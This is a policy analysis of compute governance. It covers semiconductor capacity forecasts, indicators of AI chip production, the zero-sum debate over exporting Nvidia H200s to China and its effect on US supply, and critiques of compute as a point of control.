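Mature-node capacity would matter if interposers were the scarce input. But by the earlier estimate, TSMC would need only about 6.5–13% of the world's 300 mm mature-node capacity even if every CoWoS package used a full silicon interposer. A forecaster would have to separately count the lines that can make interposers, because they could run short even as total mature-node capacity grew.

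Mature-node capacity can also fall because AI chip production is expanding, such as when TSMC converts a 28 nm fab to 4 nm. So a fall in total mature-node capacity isn't a reliable sign of even whether AI chip supply will rise or fall.

### Warning of shortages in supporting parts

To inform compute governance, a mature-node forecast would have to divide capacity by process and by part. Power chips need BCD lines, for example, and silicon capacitors need tools that etch deep trenches. The forecast would also have to estimate demand for each part and count only the fabs that customers have qualified.

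Published forecasts rarely go into this much detail. Suppose a supplier closed capacitor lines with a capacity of 10,000 wpm, about PSMC's maximum. If the world has 1.5 million wpm of 300 mm mature-node capacity, the total would fall by only 0.7%, and few readers of a forecast would notice.

TrendForce's reports on utilisation, prices and lead times are more useful than its capacity totals. But by the time lead times grow, a shortage has already begun, which leaves little time to build anything. Earlier warnings, such as PSMC's forecast of capacitor demand, tend to come from suppliers, who gain when customers fear a shortage. A government could get better evidence by asking all the main suppliers of a part, in confidence, how much capacity they have and how much of it customers have booked.

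### Estimating what China could convert

To inform compute governance, a forecast would have to list each fab's wafer size, node, owner, immersion scanners, and etching and deposition tools. SEMI tracks individual fabs, so its paid data may cover the first few items, but its public totals don't. The nearest public figure is SEMI China's forecast that China will have 37% of the world's 22–40 nm capacity in 2026.

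That figure is at best a rough ceiling. If it counts fabs by location, it includes foreign-owned ones, which Beijing could convert only by seizing them or pressuring their owners. It also counts wafers at the old node, and in the earlier example, conversion to 7 nm cut a fab's output by three-quarters. Even at that lower output, HBM still limited the number of accelerators. A mature-node forecast can therefore help rule out very high estimates of China's potential logic supply, but it can't show how many AI chips China will make.

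### Judging exposure to a legacy-chip cut-off

Mature-node forecasts are most useful for asking what would happen if China stopped exporting legacy chips. The answer depends on China's share of capacity, spare capacity elsewhere, and how much of China's output foreign customers buy. Forecasts cover only the first two.

Suppose China has 30% of world capacity, all fabs run at 91%, and one-third of Chinese output goes to foreign customers. For every 100 wafers of world capacity, ending those sales would remove about 9 wafers of supply. Fabs outside China would have about 6 wafers of spare capacity, enough to replace roughly 70% of the loss.

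| China's share of capacity | Share of Chinese output sold abroad | Share of the loss that other fabs could replace |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | one-third | 69% |
| 30% | all | 23% |
| 47% | one-third | 33% |

These are illustrations, but both shares matter a lot. The 47% figure is the highest published forecast for 2027. Even where there is spare capacity, customers may need nearly a year to move a design to another foundry.

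Forecasts of wafer capacity can also miss supply risks that arise in packaging. In October 2025, China blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a maker of simple chips, after the Dutch government took control of the company from its Chinese owner. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Germany and Britain but packages about 70% of its products in China. A forecast of wafer capacity by location would have counted much of the lost supply as European.

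Surveys like the Commerce Department's fill part of the gap because they record what companies buy, but half the companies couldn't say where their chips came from.

### Which indicators are better?

Five other indicators follow the production of AI chips more closely. The ratings for concealment in this table are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Public information | Lead time before accelerators ship | Ease of concealment |
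|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafer output | good: TSMC reports revenue by node, and analysts infer wafers | 10–16 weeks | low |
| CoWoS capacity | poor: TSMC gives growth rates, and the rest comes mostly from unnamed sources | about 8 weeks | medium |
| HBM output | fair: companies report revenue and sales commitments but few volumes | at least 8 weeks | low for the three main makers, higher for CXMT |
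| EUV deliveries | very good: ASML reports units each quarter | a year or more | very low |
| Immersion DUV deliveries | good: ASML reports units, and sales by region | a year or more | low for the delivery, high for its use |

EUV deliveries give the earliest warning because a chipmaker has to install and test a scanner before it can sell any wafers. They are also hard to hide because the scanners are the size of a bus and only one company makes them. But deliveries give only a rough estimate of output, because the number of scanners a 3 nm fab needs is uncertain and some scanners go to memory makers.

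Wafer output is a more precise indicator, but it comes later. Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments in late 2025 agree closely. Estimates of CoWoS capacity vary more and often rely on the same few sources. Packaging capacity is also easier to hide because a line can be inside a plant that packages ordinary chips.

For China, the best early indicator is probably the number of immersion scanners. A scanner that is rated at 275 wafers an hour, is available 90% of the time and runs at 70% of its rated speed can make about 125,000 exposures in a 30-day month. At 40 exposures per 7 nm-class wafer, such a scanner supports about 3,100 wafers a month, so ten would support about half of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026. The same ten scanners could make 28 nm chips instead, and ASML's sales figures don't show which chips the scanners will make. An observer would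 also need to know which fab has the scanners and what other tools it is buying.

HBM is a useful second check on China because it limits how many of those wafers can become high-end accelerators. But CXMT's output is harder to track than SK Hynix's, and finished HBM stacks are much easier to smuggle than lithography scanners.

Any of these indicators can mislead on its own because output depends on the scarcest input. A forecaster could use scanner deliveries to look a year or two ahead, then correct the estimate each quarter with data on wafers, memory and packaging. Governments can also request data that companies don't publish. IFP suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security ask TSMC for the utilisation of specific nodes and CoWoS types, and ask memory makers what share of demand they can meet. This information would be far more useful than a more detailed mature-node forecast.

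### Do exports to China cost American buyers chips?

CNAS argues that chip allocation is currently "zero-sum", meaning that each chip that goes to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. It reasons that chipmakers can't add much capacity for several years, and that older chips such as the H200 draw on the same supply of logic, memory and packaging as newer ones. In March 2026, uncertainty over Chinese sales led Nvidia to move TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin chips, which American customers were waiting for.

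The January 2026 rule partly reflects this argument. An exporter must certify that its sales won't delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for US users. Exports of each product also can't exceed half the number of units shipped for use in the United States.

Under the minimum rule, an exported chip reduces American supply only if it uses the scarce input. IFP adds the condition that someone in the United States would otherwise have received the chips made with that input. The table shows how many B200s each 100,000 new H200s would displace, depending on which input is scarce.

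| Scarce input | B200s displaced | US computing power lost for each unit China gains |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stacks | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| CoWoS wafers | about 53,000 | about 1.2 |
| Advanced logic wafers | 50,000 | about 1.1 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 |

The first row is IFP's estimate. The other rows are based on the number of large logic dies in each chip (one in an H200, two in a B200) and the number of packages that fit on a CoWoS wafer (about 30 for the H200, which is a guess from package size, and 16 for the B200). They ignore differences in yield. The B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as the H200, so in all three shortage cases the United States would lose more computing power than China gained.

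CNAS's conclusion is sound for newly made H200s in 2026, when all three inputs were short, but "one fewer" chip overstates the loss. The figures are also maximums, because part of the loss could fall on phone makers or other customers that compete for the same wafers. If Apple lost the capacity, as IFP notes, buyers of iPhones and Macs would be affected.

Different versions of an input complicate the test. The H200 uses CoWoS-S, which had unsold capacity in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L was scarce. Packaging more H200s then would not have delayed Blackwells, although the HBM in those H200s might have. Rubin uses HBM4 while the H200 uses HBM3E, so Nvidia can't move finished stacks from one to the other. But the two chips still compete for DRAM production, since SK Hynix and Micron make the dies for both generations of HBM on the same processes. H200 production would therefore take longer to affect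 Rubin than to affect the B200. In logic, similarly, a long run of H200s could delay the conversion of 5 nm lines to 3 nm, since TSMC says its advanced nodes share 85–90% of their tools.

Unlike new chips, chips already in stock need no more wafers or memory, so exporting them deprives American buyers only if those buyers would otherwise have bought them. IFP finds weak public evidence that they would have. Sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s. Yet H200 rental prices rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at $27,000, below the $30,000–34,000 that US online sellers charged, and some American customers might have bought them at that lower price.

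CNAS supports exports to allies, but the zero-sum argument applies to them too, because a B200 in an allied country uses the same scarce memory as one in China. CNAS answers that most chip exports go to data centres that American companies build abroad, so those companies still get the computing power. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on who uses the chips and for what, not on the shortage.

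An exporter would probably struggle to prove that it hasn't diverted capacity, because the rule gives no method and Nvidia doesn't know what TSMC or SK Hynix would otherwise have done with the capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that a strict reading of the rule would probably block most or all exports, while a loose one would address none of the concerns behind the controls. The rule may also miss the scarcest input, HBM, because one condition refers to "foundry capacity" and HBM comes from memory makers. A separate condition on delays to US orders covers HBM only if officials trace those delays back to memory.

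### The case for exports

Supporters of exports mostly make a long-term argument about dependence. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argued that it was better for America if China relied on US-designed chips than if it went without them, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Jeffrey Kessler made a similar case when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the January rule, saying controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The government also collects a 25% fee on these sales, according to JD Supra.

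ITIF (2025), a US technology policy think tank, argues that controls hurt American companies, push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers, and speed up China's progress by giving Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips. The last claim is plausible, since a captive market helps Huawei improve its products. But self-sufficiency was already a Chinese goal before the main AI chip controls began in 2022. ITIF itself quotes an estimate that China has probably spent the equivalent of the US CHIPS Act almost every year since 2014.

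An article by CNAS (2025) disputes the idea that selling chips to China makes it dependent on the United States. Unlike electricity, which a supplier can cut off at any time, a chip keeps working after the sale, and its owner can run Chinese software on it. CNAS points out that US labs are already reducing their reliance on Nvidia's software. Washington does have some leverage because chips wear out and customers want newer ones, but a threat to stop sales is weaker if China can stockpile chips first.

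Exports would probably bring in too little money to fund much new capacity, so they would do little to weaken the zero-sum argument over time. A million H200s at $27,000 each would bring in $27 billion, while Huang expected at least $1 trillion from Blackwell and Rubin through 2027. Nvidia doesn't need Chinese orders to justify more production, and new fabs would take years to build.

Much of the disagreement is about quantity. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the key question is whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million, because computing power leads to better products, more revenue and then more research. IFP estimates that the January rule permits up to about 1 million. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* says the total could reach 2 million and criticises the rule for failing to protect America's relative lead.

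IFP also says a million chips would give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as China could produce itself in 2026. That ratio now looks too high, because Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and an H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. Exports on that scale would still roughly double China's new supply.

### Is computing power a good point of control?

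*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case for compute governance. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Only a few companies make these chips, and governments can count the chips, measure their performance and withhold them. These properties let governments see who is developing advanced AI, direct computing power towards uses they favour, and enforce rules.

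Mature-node capacity mostly lacks these properties. Many of the more than 1,600 fabs and lines on SEMI's list could make ordinary power chips, and a wafer of display drivers provides no information about AI development. The main exception is the immersion scanner, which few companies make and both mature and advanced fabs use.

An early version of the chokepoint argument, Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), recommended a different policy from today's. The United States and its allies would restrict EUV and immersion scanners but broadly allow chip sales for peaceful commercial use. China would remain dependent on imported chips, and governments could still block dangerous uses. This plan combines Huang's idea of dependence with strict controls on tools. It made more sense when selling a chip to China didn't leave fewer to sell elsewhere.

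The most serious objection to controlling compute is that AI developers keep finding ways to use less of it. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) cites research that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years the same chips could train a model that would originally have needed eight times as many. A limit such as 12 million TPP therefore becomes looser each year unless officials lower it.

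Sara Hooker (2024) makes a related criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold can miss dangerous small models and burden harmless large ones. Her criticism is less damaging to export controls, because she is addressing rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, while export controls aim mainly to limit a country's total supply of it.

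Egan thinks efficiency gains don't remove the need for chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model just over four months after OpenAI's o1. R1 performed about as well and used far less computing power than comparable Western models. But reproducing a known advance takes fewer resources than making it first, and DeepSeek's chief executive said his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips. More chips also help researchers find new efficiencies. Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models.

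Controls have other problems. Smuggling weakens them, and Egan warns that relying on them too heavily could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. The November 2026 rule will test that concern by adding licence requirements for countries such as Singapore and Brazil. Sastry, Heim and colleagues warn that compute governance could invade privacy and concentrate power. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and reviewing controls regularly.

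Chip controls probably limit the scale of AI use more than they limit any single capability. A country with few chips may still train one strong model, especially by following others' work, but it will struggle to run that model for millions of users. IFP expects that running models will use up to two-thirds of AI computing power in 2026, so a shortage of chips remains a serious handicap even as training becomes more efficient.
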